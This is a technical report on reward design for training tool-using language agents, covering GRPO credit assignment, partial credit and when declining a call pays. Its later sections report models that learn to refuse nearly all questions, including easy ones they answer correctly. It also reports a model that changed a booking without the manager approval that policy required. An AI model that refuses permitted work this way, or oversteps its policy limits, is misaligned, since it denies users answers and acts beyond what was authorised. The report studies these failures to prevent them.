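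The final score also applies to every call in the task. If a model makes eight good calls and then a bad one that ruins the result, GRPO gives all nine the same negative advantage. If the answer is right, GRPO reinforces any pointless calls made along the way.

Partial credit helps when success is rare, because it gives a nearly finished attempt a higher reward than one that made little progress. But every call in an attempt still gets the same advantage. Giving different calls different advantages is a separate choice, which a trainer can make even with a binary reward.

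### Four rewards for planning a trip

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. The model reads a request for a trip, searches a local database with six tools, and writes an itinerary. The example solutions in the training data averaged 9.2 tool calls each.

A program checks each itinerary against commonsense rules, such as not inventing facts, and against the user's requirements, such as a budget. A plan succeeds only if it passes every check of both kinds. The team turned these checks into four rewards:

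| Reward | What earns credit |
|---|---|
| Dense | The share of checks passed, plus credit for passing all of one kind and for complete success |
| Intermediate | Passing all the commonsense checks, meeting all the requirements, and complete success |
| Success-only | Complete success, and nothing else (a binary reward) |
| Curriculum | Dense at first, changing to success-only during training |

The untrained Qwen2.5 models almost never succeeded, so the team first fine-tuned them on 1,198 successful examples from a larger model. It then trained them with GRPO on 1,000 requests, with eight rollouts for each. Afterwards it tested the models on 1,000 new travel requests and on seven sets of factual questions, for which the only tool was a Wikipedia search. These are the success rates on travel and the average accuracies on the questions, in percent:

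| Reward | Travel, 1.5B | Travel, 3B | Travel, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Intermediate | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| Success-only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| Curriculum | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

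Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models need staged guidance on long tasks, while the 7B model can use the dense reward directly. They also note that the success-only reward was never the best. But it came second at 1.5B and 7B, trailing by 1.1 and 1.9 points, and with 1,000 test requests, the choice of requests alone could produce gaps of that size. At 1.5B, neither the dense nor the intermediate reward beat the success-only one, which suggests that small models don't simply need more partial credit.

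The binary reward probably did about as well as the graded one because of the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a group of eight rollouts would almost never have contained a success. If all requests were equally hard, about 44% of groups would contain one at a success rate of 6.9%, and about 83% would at 19.7%.

Partial credit sometimes improved one part of the task but worsened the other. At 7B, the model trained with the intermediate reward passed all the commonsense checks on 89.8% of requests, compared with 78.3% for the success-only model. But it met all the user's requirements on only 60.0% of requests, compared with 64.0%, and its overall success rate was lower. This resembles the stall that Shang and colleagues described, in which a model learns the easier part of a task and neglects the harder part. At 3B, however, the intermediate reward beat the success-only reward on both parts.

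Other training choices had larger effects than the reward. At 3B, with the curriculum reward, training only on hard requests gave a success rate of 25.9%, compared with 49.9% for a mix of easy, medium and hard ones. At 1.5B, with the intermediate reward, success rose from 30.1% with GRPO to 36.9% with a variant that discards groups with identical rewards, and to 37.5% with another that branches an attempt according to the model's uncertainty. At 7B, with the dense reward, both variants scored more than four points below plain GRPO.

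The dense reward gave the best 7B travel planner but lowered that model's accuracy on factual questions by 5.2 points. Wu and colleagues blame overly dense rewards for fitting the model too closely to travel planning. However, the success-only reward, the least detailed of all, also lowered the 7B model's accuracy on the questions, by 3.2 points. At 1.5B, the curriculum reward was the best for travel and the worst for questions. The intermediate reward was the only one that never ranked below second on the questions, and the team recommends it for that balance.

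TravelPlanner can't show whether a reward makes a model decline requests more often. Success requires a valid itinerary, so a model can't raise its score by declining. The team also checked that every training request had a solution, so no model in the study was rewarded for recognising an impossible request.

### A binary check at Microsoft and a rubric at Scale

Two companies have reported large gains from training models on long business tasks, using opposite kinds of reward. Neither trained the same model with the other kind, so their results don't show which works better.

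*The check that catches agent failures can also train them* (Kundu and Milletari, Microsoft, November 2026) uses a binary reward of 1 if an attempt passes and 0 if it fails. The model works in a sandbox called ThinkingBox, where it talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduced the sandbox, describes programs that check the final records and any side effects. On a minority of tasks, a language model also answers a narrow yes-or-no question about the conversation.

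*Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes a graded reward at the data company Scale. Each task has a rubric, a list of things the model should do or find out. A language model marks each item as passed or failed, and the reward is the share of essential items passed. An attempt that passes three of five essential items earns 0.6.

| | Microsoft | Dumitru and colleagues |
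|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Reward | Binary, on the final state | Graded, on the essential steps |
| Training tasks | 187, chosen for mixed results | 3,000 |
| Weights updated | All | A small added set (LoRA) |
| Benchmark | ThinkingBox-Bench, 507 tasks | MCP Atlas |
| Main result | Attempts passed: 51.7% to 60.8% | Tasks with at least 75% of the rubric passed: 7.7% to 17.3% |

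Microsoft addressed the binary reward's main weakness through its choice of tasks. Before training, the team ran the model several times on each candidate task and kept those with an estimated success rate between 8% and 90%. A group of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure 49% of the time at the lower limit and 57% of the time at the upper limit. During training, the team also replaced any group whose rewards were all the same.

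The trained model became more consistent but solved slightly fewer tasks. Of the 507 tasks, the number it passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, while the number it passed at least once fell from 453 to 446. The same reward also helped a much weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, which went from passing 5.7% of attempts to 13.3% with LoRA training.

A check on the final records can also reward a model for not making a forbidden change, which matters for the trade-off between calling and declining. In one task, a traveller asks to change a hotel booking, but company policy requires a manager's approval first. Before training, the model made the change anyway in 15 of 20 attempts. After training, it left the booking and payments alone in all 20, though one attempt still failed because the model missed a required tag.

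One example can't show how the model's restraint changed overall. Across 12 models the team tested, 43% of failed attempts included a change nobody had asked for, and 25% lacked a required change. The post doesn't give the same breakdown before and after training. The higher pass rate suggests that the model did more than become cautious, because a model that stopped making changes would fail every task that needs one.

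How far the skill transfers is also unclear. The post calls the benchmark out-of-distribution because its business domains, data and policies differ from those in training. But PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), an article from a Korean developer community, reports that the training code's documentation doesn't claim this and instead describes the result as transfer to unseen tasks in the same workflow domain. The 187 training tasks are not public, so outsiders can't check how similar they are to the benchmark tasks.

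A binary reward can still teach a model that fails most of its attempts. Under GRPO, a failed attempt gets a negative advantage if another attempt in its group succeeds. Dumitru and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that a binary reward would have taught their model little because more than 85% of its attempts did not fully solve the task. If 15% of attempts succeeded and all tasks were equally hard, 73% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. The share would be lower in practice because real tasks vary in difficulty. Their post doesn't include a run with a binary reward, so it can't show how much the model would have learned from one.

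They also say that the model learns from the rubric which calls were relevant, but their own sample attempt shows why it may not. The model had to compare numbers of billing complaints and look up customer feedback. It found the right tickets, then mistook a name in the data for a listed company and made five calls to look up share prices. Of the seven rubric items shown, it passed the two for choosing the right tool and search term and failed the five for finding the right facts. If that attempt scored above its group's average, ordinary GRPO would reinforce the share-price calls along with the ticket search.

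Their benchmark scores also give partial credit. The model passed at least half of the rubric on 31.9% of tasks, up from 15.8%, but the post gives no figure for tasks completed in full. After training, the model might have nearly finished many more tasks without completing many more.

### Giving each call its own credit

*Knowing When to Ask* spreads a binary score over the parts of an attempt. Its method, CARL (Competence-Aware Reinforcement Learning), trains a critic, an extra network that estimates the chance of a right final answer. It makes an estimate before and after each search, and again after the model has picked out the useful information. The advantage of each part is the change in the estimate:

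$$A_k = V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$$

$V(s_k)$ is the estimate just before part $k$. For the last part, the actual score of 0 or 1 replaces $V(s_{k+1})$. Here is how a failed attempt might look:

| Part of the attempt | Estimate before | Estimate after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a good search | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Copies the wrong name from the results | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 0.2 | 0 (actual score) | −0.2 |

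The method reinforces the good search even though the attempt failed. It compares each part of the attempt with the critic's estimate rather than with a group of attempts, so it doesn't need another attempt to have succeeded. A pointless search barely changes the estimate, so it gets almost no credit.

*Knowing When to Ask* reports that CARL beat the best rival reinforcement learning method on three sets of questions that need searches, by 6.7 points for a 7B Qwen model and 9.6 points for a 3B one. On questions it could answer from memory, the 7B model used tools 53% less often than a model trained with PPO, and its accuracy was 9.8 points higher.

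By comparison, replacing the binary exact match with credit for overlapping words gained the 3B model only 0.2 points (48.2% against 48.0%). Many of the answers are short names or numbers, for which the two scores may often agree, so the result may not hold for longer outputs. CARL also makes the model replace each raw search result with a short extract, so the comparison with rival methods doesn't isolate the effect of where the credit goes. CARL needs a good critic too, since the 7B model's accuracy on one benchmark was about nine points lower when the critic had no preliminary training.

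Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, assign credit without a critic. Their method, GTPO, is for models that solve problems by writing and running code over several turns. Each turn has its own reward $r_m$: −0.1 for a format error, and up to 1 for the answer in the last turn. The program then adds up the rewards from turn $j$ to the final turn $T$, giving less weight to later ones:

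$$R_j = \sum_{m=j}^{T} \gamma^{\,m-j}\, r_m$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.9, GTPO gives the three turns of a correct attempt with no format errors scores of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A format error in the second turn would lower the first two scores to 0.72 and 0.8, whereas the GRPO baseline gives the whole attempt 0 for the same error. GTPO then computes advantages by comparing all the turns in all the attempts.

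GTPO also gives partial credit to wrong answers. It computes the average similarity between the failed attempt's code and the code in the group's successful attempts, then multiplies it by 0.5. A failed attempt with an average similarity of 0.8 earns 0.4 for its final turn. If every attempt in the group failed, there is no successful code to compare with, so none of them earns partial credit.

On five maths benchmarks, GTPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average from 49.8% with GRPO to 51.3%. An ablation on two of the benchmarks added the components one at a time:

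| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.9 |
| With a reward for each turn | 46.2 |
| With discounting as well | 45.3 |
| With partial credit as well | 46.9 |

Partial credit added 1.6 points to the version with discounting. Most of the overall gain came from the turn rewards, but this may be largely because they punish format errors less harshly. Without discounting, every turn in an attempt with no format errors gets the same score, whether the turn is good or bad. The attribution is shaky in any case, because the paper lists exactly the same scores for an undiscounted run that seems to include partial credit.

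GTPO also made the model use tools more. By step 40 of training, nearly 98% of attempts under GTPO contained code, while the share under GRPO levelled off at about 85%. More tool use isn't always an improvement. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the original model scored 93.8% without tools, compared with 89.8% after GTPO and 87.4% after GRPO. The attempts had at most three turns, so these results are weak evidence about tasks with dozens of calls.

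### Rewarding calls that make the model more certain

*Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judges each call by whether the model's entropy, its uncertainty about the next token, falls afterwards. The paper's two rewards, called "sparse" and "dense", are both graded because they start from F1, a score for how well the words of the answer match the reference.

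The sparse reward applies one score to the whole attempt. If $m$ of its $n$ calls reduce entropy, the reward is

$$r = \text{F1} \cdot \frac{m}{n}$$

An attempt with no calls receives its F1 score as its reward. The dense reward scores each call separately, as F1 × (1 + α) if the call reduces entropy and F1 otherwise, where α sets the size of the bonus. The trainer applies the resulting advantage to the reasoning just before the call.

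These are the results over two sets of competition maths problems and three of factual questions:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B calls per task | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy (%) | Llama-3.1-8B calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 37.2 | 3.98 | 31.7 | 5.42 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 38.9 | 1.97 | 36.4 | 2.02 |
| Sparse | 37.8 | 1.64 | 36.4 | 1.66 |
| Dense | 42.4 | 3.99 | 39.0 | 3.60 |

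In Li and colleagues' table, the sparse reward cut tool calls by 35% for Qwen and 48% for Llama compared with the average of the baselines. They report the cut as 72%, but that figure matches how many more calls the baselines made than the sparse version, averaged over the two models. Compared with ordinary GRPO alone, the cut was about 17%.

The dense reward's gain in accuracy came mostly from maths. Qwen averaged 50.4% on the three sets of factual questions under both the dense reward and ordinary GRPO, so its whole gain came from the two maths sets. Those sets are small, and the team's five repeats of each evaluation don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

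Falling entropy is also an imperfect sign of a useful call, because a model can become more certain of something false. In a preliminary test, the team compared calls that a language model had judged good with calls it had judged bad. Entropy fell on average after the good calls in five of six combinations of model and task, but rose slightly for Llama on search questions.

The formulas help explain why the two rewards affected the number of calls so differently. Under the sparse reward, an attempt with calls never gets a higher reward than the same answer without calls, because $m/n$ is at most 1. A single call that fails to reduce entropy lowers the reward, and later calls that do reduce it can recover only part of the loss. A model that can answer correctly without calls gets the full reward by making none. The dense reward has no such penalty and gives its bonus only for calls, and both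 models made about twice as many calls under it as under ordinary GRPO.

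## When does a reward make declining pay more than calling?

Declining has a higher expected reward than calling when the chance that no tool fits is high compared with the chance of getting the call right. If wrong calls earn partial credit, the chance that no tool fits must be higher still before declining is the better choice. But training doesn't always lead a model to the choice with the higher expected reward, and some rewards that seem sensible in theory can make it stop answering altogether.

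### The break-even point

This derivation is original to this report. Suppose the model can't be sure whether any tool fits a request. Let $q$ be the probability that no call is right, and $p$ the probability that the model's call is right if one is needed. The binary reward is 1 for a right call or a correct rejection, and 0 for anything else.

A model that declines earns $q$ on average. A model that calls earns $(1-q)\,p$, because the request has to need a call and the call has to be right. Declining pays more when $q > (1-q)\,p$, which rearranges to

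$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

If the model gets 30% of needed calls right, declining has the higher expected reward once the probability that no tool fits exceeds 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. Declining can therefore be the better choice even when a tool probably fits.

Now suppose a wrong call earns half credit if the request needed a call. When a call is needed, calling earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average, and the threshold rises to 0.65/1.65, or 0.39. For any $q$ between 0.23 and 0.39, declining earns more under the binary reward, but calling earns more under the graded one.

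| Chance that a needed call is right | Threshold, binary | Threshold, half credit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Partial credit matters most for a weak model because it makes more wrong calls. Neither threshold can exceed 0.5, because a call never earns more than a correct rejection.

The same reasoning covers other rewards. Let $A$ be how much more calling earns than declining, on average, when a call is needed. Let $B$ be how much more declining earns than calling when none is needed. Declining pays when

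$$q > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

A penalty for skipped calls raises $A$ and the threshold. A penalty for needless calls raises $B$ and lowers it.

If every request in the training data needs a call, $q$ is 0 and declining never earns more reward than calling. This was the case in the Tool-N1 training by Zhang and colleagues and the MATCH training by Liu and colleagues.

### How much does the training data matter?

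A model that can tell which requests need a call will usually put $q$ close to 0 or 1, so the exact threshold will rarely matter. For a model that can't, $q$ is the share of training requests that need no call. Laskar and colleagues found shares of 0% in xLAM, 56% in ToolACE and 73% in Glaive-FC-v2, a set of mostly multi-turn conversations. A model that can't tell the requests apart would get the most reward by always calling on xLAM and never calling on the other two, however good its calls were.

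About 40% of the prompts in the mixture of the three datasets need no call. Under a binary reward, always calling would earn more reward on that mixture than always declining only if the model got more than about 68% of the needed calls right.

Their results fit this prediction only partly. After GRPO training on ToolACE alone, xLAM accuracy fell by 19 to 35 points for three of their six models. Every xLAM request needs a call, so a drift towards declining could explain the drop. But training on Glaive, which has even more no-call examples, raised xLAM accuracy for all six models. The scores also don't separate skipped calls from wrong ones.

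### Penalising mistakes and Chow's rule

A trainer can also encourage a model to abstain (decline to answer) without checking whether abstaining was right. A common reward for factual questions pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Let $p$ now be the overall chance that an attempt is right, which for a tool call includes the chance that a tool fits at all. An attempt earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average, so it beats abstaining when

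$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should attempt a question only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, as *TIAR* (2026) also derives. A penalty of 4 raises the required probability of being right from 0.5 to 0.8.

This is a version of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. In Chow's setting, a mistake has a penalty of 1, a right answer has none, and rejecting has a fixed penalty in between. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states formally that the system should reject if the likeliest class has a probability of at most 1 minus the rejection penalty. If that penalty is 0.2, the system should answer only when the probability is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities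 of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the system only has to determine which side of the threshold the probability is on.

Under the reward above, a right answer earns $1+\lambda$ more than a wrong one and 1 more than abstaining, so the cost of rejecting is $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the cost of a wrong answer. With a penalty of $\lambda = 4$, this fraction is 0.2.

The binary reward in the first derivation differs because it credits declining only when declining is right. "No call" is then one more possible answer, and the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

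Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known. In real problems they usually have to be estimated, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

A rule of this kind can work well on a model that has already been trained, given reasonable estimates of its chance of success. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets a model abstain at any point while writing an answer. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining earns a fixed amount in between, so the best policy is to stop when the chance of success falls below that amount. A small network estimates this chance from the model's internal states. On a set of olympiad problems, the language model Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When it abstained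 on 90% of attempts, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the baseline methods.

### When training overshoots the threshold

The same kind of reward is riskier during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that search agents trained from scratch with a reward of 0.05 for refusing refused 99.9% of the time. By Chow's reasoning, refusing should have a higher expected reward than answering only when the chance of a right answer is below 5%.

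GRPO may be part of the reason, if the baseline used it as the team's own method did. In a group with three wrong answers and one refusal, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the refusal gets the same advantage a fully right answer would have had in its place, however small the refusal's reward.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested different penalties on the GSM8K school maths problems, with rewards of 1, 0 and $-\lambda$. Below a critical penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of 500 new problems, about the same as before training. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had originally solved in all eight attempts.

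The model did not apply Chow's rule problem by problem in either case. With the lower penalties, it still answered most of the problems on which its initial accuracy was too low for answering to have a higher expected reward than declining. In one such run, answering had the higher expected reward only above 75% accuracy, and the model's accuracy on the training problems it answered passed that level within 40 steps. The outcome depended on whether the model learned to answer accurately before it learned to stop answering.

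### Why abstaining can become permanent

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can come to abstain on questions it would almost certainly get right. Training normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but the paper shows that the penalty's pull back toward that model fades along with the learning signal from the reward.

Suppose the model attempts an answer with probability $P$, and let $v$ be the corresponding logit, $\log(P/(1-P))$. Let $v_0$ be its value in the original model, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away. If $m$ is the average reward for attempting an answer, training changes the logit at the rate

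$$P(1-P)\,\big[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

The term with $m$ comes from the reward, and the other term pulls the model back toward the original model. Both are multiplied by $P(1-P)$, which approaches 0 as the model stops answering.

For example, take a penalty of 4 for wrong answers and a 55% average chance of being right. An attempt then earns 5 × 0.55 − 4 = −1.25 on average. If the original model answered 90% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.01, the two forces are:

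| Chance of answering | Push towards abstaining | Pull back towards answering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.0055 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.0040 |
| 1% | 0.012 | 0.00067 |
| 0.1% | 0.0012 | 0.00009 |

The reward never pushes the model strongly enough toward answering, and by the last row it barely pushes the model either way. With a 0.1% chance of answering, all eight rollouts abstain in 99.2% of groups, so the reward provides no signal in those groups.

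The penalty for moving away from the original model is weak because it depends mainly on what the new model does, not on what it has stopped doing. In the example, the penalty for never answering again is only 0.01 × log(1/0.1), or about 0.02, while answering 90% of the time loses about 1.1 per question. Measuring the distance from the original model to the new one would make the penalty for never answering infinite, but trainers normally measure it in the other direction.

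Collapse requires three conditions, and Che and colleagues show that removing any one of them prevents it in the models they analyse:

- Answering every question loses reward on average.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.
- The decisions for different questions depend on shared parameters with a limited range.

The last condition explains why the model stops answering easy questions too. Bad results on hard questions lower its tendency to answer any question. If each question had its own logit, the model would approach Chow's rule.

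### The collapse law

Collapse into abstention can look like progress on a training curve. Abstaining earns 0 and answering earns a negative reward on average, so the average reward rises towards 0 as the model stops answering.

Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. In the simplified equation, when $P$ is small, the logit falls at a rate proportional to $P$, so $P$ falls at a rate proportional to $P^2$. The solution is a $1/t$ curve, so doubling the training time roughly halves the remaining loss. The model can eventually recover by learning which questions are worth answering, but this may take far longer than a normal training run.

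GRPO changes both the speed of the collapse and the threshold. While most groups still contain several answers, dividing by the standard deviation speeds up the decline to about $1/t^2$. Once answers are so rare that no group contains more than one, a lone answer has an advantage of $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. In a group of eight, this is ±2.65.

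GRPO then acts as if the penalty were 1, which lowers the threshold to 0.5. With a penalty of 4.5, Chow's threshold is 0.82, so GRPO encourages rare answers to questions with a 50% to 82% chance of success, even though those answers lose reward on average. Discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones does not prevent the collapse. Each update becomes more informative but needs more rollouts, and the expected push per rollout stays the same.

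### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using short factual questions and a penalty of 4.5. They chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose reward. On 80% of the questions, the model was initially right only 15% to 35% of the time, and on the other 20% it was right at least 90% of the time. Its first token had to be either "answer" or "refuse". The team subtracted the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion could not have caused the result.

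On 500 new questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from essentially 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When the team forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

The collapse came from the reward signal on the hard questions. In a control run that removed this signal and left everything else the same, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 100%. By the end of the original runs, the gradient from the reward was zero and the pull back to the original model was almost zero.

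A single run with the 7B model also collapsed within ten steps. It barely answered for about 6,000 steps, then recovered before step 8,000. Its median probability of answering the easy questions returned to 100%, but the mean was only 65%, so it still refused many of them.

These experiments cover one model family, with a question mixture designed to meet the conditions for collapse. They did not test free-text refusals, the usual way a tool-calling model declines. Other teams have trained models to abstain without a collapse. Che and colleagues note that one such method, TruthRL, used a penalty of only 1 and was probably trained on data where answering earned more reward on average than abstaining.

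### Asking for confidence instead

The repair is to stop offering abstention as a choice during training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. After training, the application withholds any answer whose confidence is below Chow's threshold. The training reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ sets how much correctness counts. The rest is a Brier score, which is highest on average when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. With $\alpha$ = 2, a wrong answer earns 0.19 at 90% confidence and 0.99 at 10% confidence, while a right answer at 90% confidence earns 2.99.

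The separate reward for correctness is necessary because the Brier score alone can reward a model for becoming less accurate. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.4 receives 0.76 on average, whereas one that is always wrong and reports 0 receives 1. Che and colleagues show that any $\alpha$ above 1 removes this incentive.

The tests used $\alpha = 2$. For the 1.5B model, coverage (the share of questions it would answer at the threshold) rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run. The team read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added component, so the results don't show that a model could learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

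The equivalent for tool calls would be to have the model write its best call every time and state its confidence, then run the call only if that confidence is high enough. When no tool fits, every call is wrong, so the model should learn to report low confidence. Che and colleagues did not test this.

### Does the derivation explain ToolRL?

The simple derivation predicts that a coarser reward leads to more rejections, but in Qian and colleagues' comparison, the smallest model rejected far less often under the coarse reward than under the original one.

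When the rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a well-formatted call with one wrong argument, like the earlier Fahrenheit call, earns 0.83 under the original reward and 0.14 under the coarse one. The smallest Qwen model got 16% of calls right before training. If all its wrong calls were of this kind, the threshold for declining, according to the derivation, would be 0.46 under the original reward and 0.22 under the coarse one.

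About 28% of the training requests probably needed no call. A model that couldn't tell which ones should therefore have started to decline under the coarse reward and to call under the original. This prediction assumes that the original reward gives full credit for a correct rejection. If the code counts 0/0 as 0, the threshold for the original reward is at least 0.86, and the prediction is even further from the result.

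GRPO weakens the prediction because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the difference in the size of the reward gap. In a group with two such wrong calls and two skipped calls, the wrong calls have an advantage of +1 and the skipped calls −1 under both rewards. The coarse reward still separates wrong calls from skipped ones because of its format point. According to *GD$^2$PO* (2026), the parts of a reply that ToolRL's format rule requires depend on the reference answer, so a skipped call does not earn the format point when the reference contains a call. A strictly binary reward would give this group no signal.

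Under GRPO, the original reward still discourages skipping more strongly than the coarse one, as predicted. If a group contains one right call, two wrong calls and one skipped call, the skipped call's advantage is −1.70 under the original reward and −0.81 under the coarse one.

The model could have scored low on rejection under the coarse reward because it got better at calling. After training, it got over 75% of BFCL's calls right under all four rewards. If it was about as accurate on the training requests, the threshold would be at least 44% even under the coarse reward, well above 28%. A model that still couldn't tell which requests to decline would then earn the most reward by always calling.

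Over-calling can also sustain itself. If the model declines only 5% of the time, 81% of groups of four responses contain no rejection for GRPO to reinforce when no tool fits. An early drift towards calling could persist, which might be why most of the smallest model's runs ended with very low rejection scores. This doesn't explain why the run with the original reward did better. That model may have learned to distinguish requests that fit a tool from those that don't, or the result may be due to chance.

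### What the simple model leaves out

The derivation treats $p$ and $q$ as fixed, but training changes both. It also treats each request separately, although a model uses the same parameters for all its decisions. Bad results on one kind of question can stop a model from answering another kind, as the collapse experiments show.

It also assumes that training and testing involve the same kind of rejection. One of ToolRL's training requests asks for the status of a computing job without giving the job's ID, and the reference reply asks for the ID. BFCL's irrelevance items offer a tool that cannot fulfill the request. Learning one kind of rejection may help a model with the other, but the reward alone is not enough to predict how much. The MATCH model became better at declining even though its training reward never favored declining.

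Using the same reward for every tool ignores that a needless cancellation, which can lose someone a flight, does much more harm than a needless weather lookup, which wastes a moment. By Chow's rule, the model should need much more confidence to cancel than to look up the weather. A trainer can set a larger penalty for wrongly calling the riskier tool, but under GRPO much of the difference may disappear. With a reliable confidence score, the application could set a separate threshold for each tool and change it without retraining.

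## Do trained models skip calls, or make too many?

Trained models both skip calls and make too many, and the same reward can lead to either. In one experiment, GRPO training that rewarded only correct final answers raised the share of questions on which a model used a tool from 68% to 75%. When the model had first been trained to imitate a different set of examples, the same GRPO training cut that share from 51% to 5%.

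A model may make fewer calls after training because skipping them earns more reward, even when it needs them. It may also have dropped only calls that weren't helping. Or it may have learned to refuse during supervised training, in which case the reward didn't cause the drop. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing accuracy as well as the number of calls before and after reinforcement learning, and ideally doing a second run in which only the reward differs.

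### One reward, three starting models

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and could use two tools, one to zoom in and one to run Python code. They fine-tuned it on three sets of 2,000 examples. The tool-using examples contained one call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. Every set also included the same 500 examples without calls. The team then trained all three models with GRPO in exactly the same way, with a binary reward for the final answer. These are the results on five benchmarks, in percent:

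| Calls per tool-using example | Used a tool before GRPO | Used a tool after GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO, tools on | Accuracy after GRPO, tools off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7 | 75.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5 | 20.8 | 67.7 | 70.6 |
| 4 or more | 50.6 | 5.4 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

With tools enabled, the three models ended within 1.5 points of each other in accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference in how they worked.

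A short derivation explains why the paths diverged. Suppose a share $I$ of the attempts at a question use a tool and are right with probability $C$, while the rest answer directly and are right with probability $D$. The average reward is $IC + (1-I)D$, so an attempt with a tool beats the average by $(1-I)(C-D)$. In the paper's simplified model of training, the share of attempts that use a tool therefore changes at the rate

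$$I(1-I)(C-D)$$

Calls become more common if they raise the chance of a right answer and rarer if they lower it. The number of calls demonstrated in the examples doesn't matter in itself.

The accuracies with tools on and off before GRPO give a rough estimate of $C$ and $D$. If the models' direct answers were as accurate as their answers with tools switched off, $D$ was about 60%, 62% and 64% for the three models, and $C$ was about 59%, 37% and 24%. Calling made almost no difference to the first model and did serious damage to the third. (Some of that gap may arise because the models called on harder questions.)

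The model trained on the longest examples therefore learned to skip unhelpful calls. Before GRPO, having tools available lowered its accuracy by 20 points. Afterwards, it lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, so the model still did slightly better without tools.

But the model that cut back on calls had learned to make them badly. Hu and colleagues noticed that the training examples with many calls averaged only 161 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 623 in the single-call set. They cut the set to 320 examples, keeping 80 without calls and the 240 with the longest reasoning per call, selected separately for each tool. They repeated these to match the original amount of training and ran GRPO again. Accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%, and having tools available now improved it by 1.2 points. A random selection matched for source, tool, number of calls and length reached 68.4%,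 so longer reasoning explains only part of the improvement.

On two benchmarks, the better model called tools more often than the model trained on all the long examples. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, it called them less often, on 0.6% of questions compared with 2.2%, and its accuracy was 2 points higher.

### Which calls did training remove?

In *When Should a VLM Look?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined each call made by a model that answers questions about images and can crop a region to look at it more closely. They measured how strongly the model favoured the right answer after seeing the crop. They repeated the measurement with the model forced to answer immediately, and again with random patches of the image in place of the crop. A call passes as both needed and used if the real crop beats both alternatives by a set margin.

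They trained the same starting model with several rewards. The calls and the first accuracy column below are for V\*, a visual search benchmark. The number of useful calls is the number of calls times the share that passed both tests.

| Reward | Calls per question | Useful calls per question | V\* accuracy (%) | Average over seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 2.68 | 0.32 | 71.7 | 65.0 |
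| Right answers only | 1.84 | 0.33 | 80.1 | 68.9 |
| Answers, with a charge for unhelpful calls | 1.35 | 0.51 | 81.2 | 70.0 |
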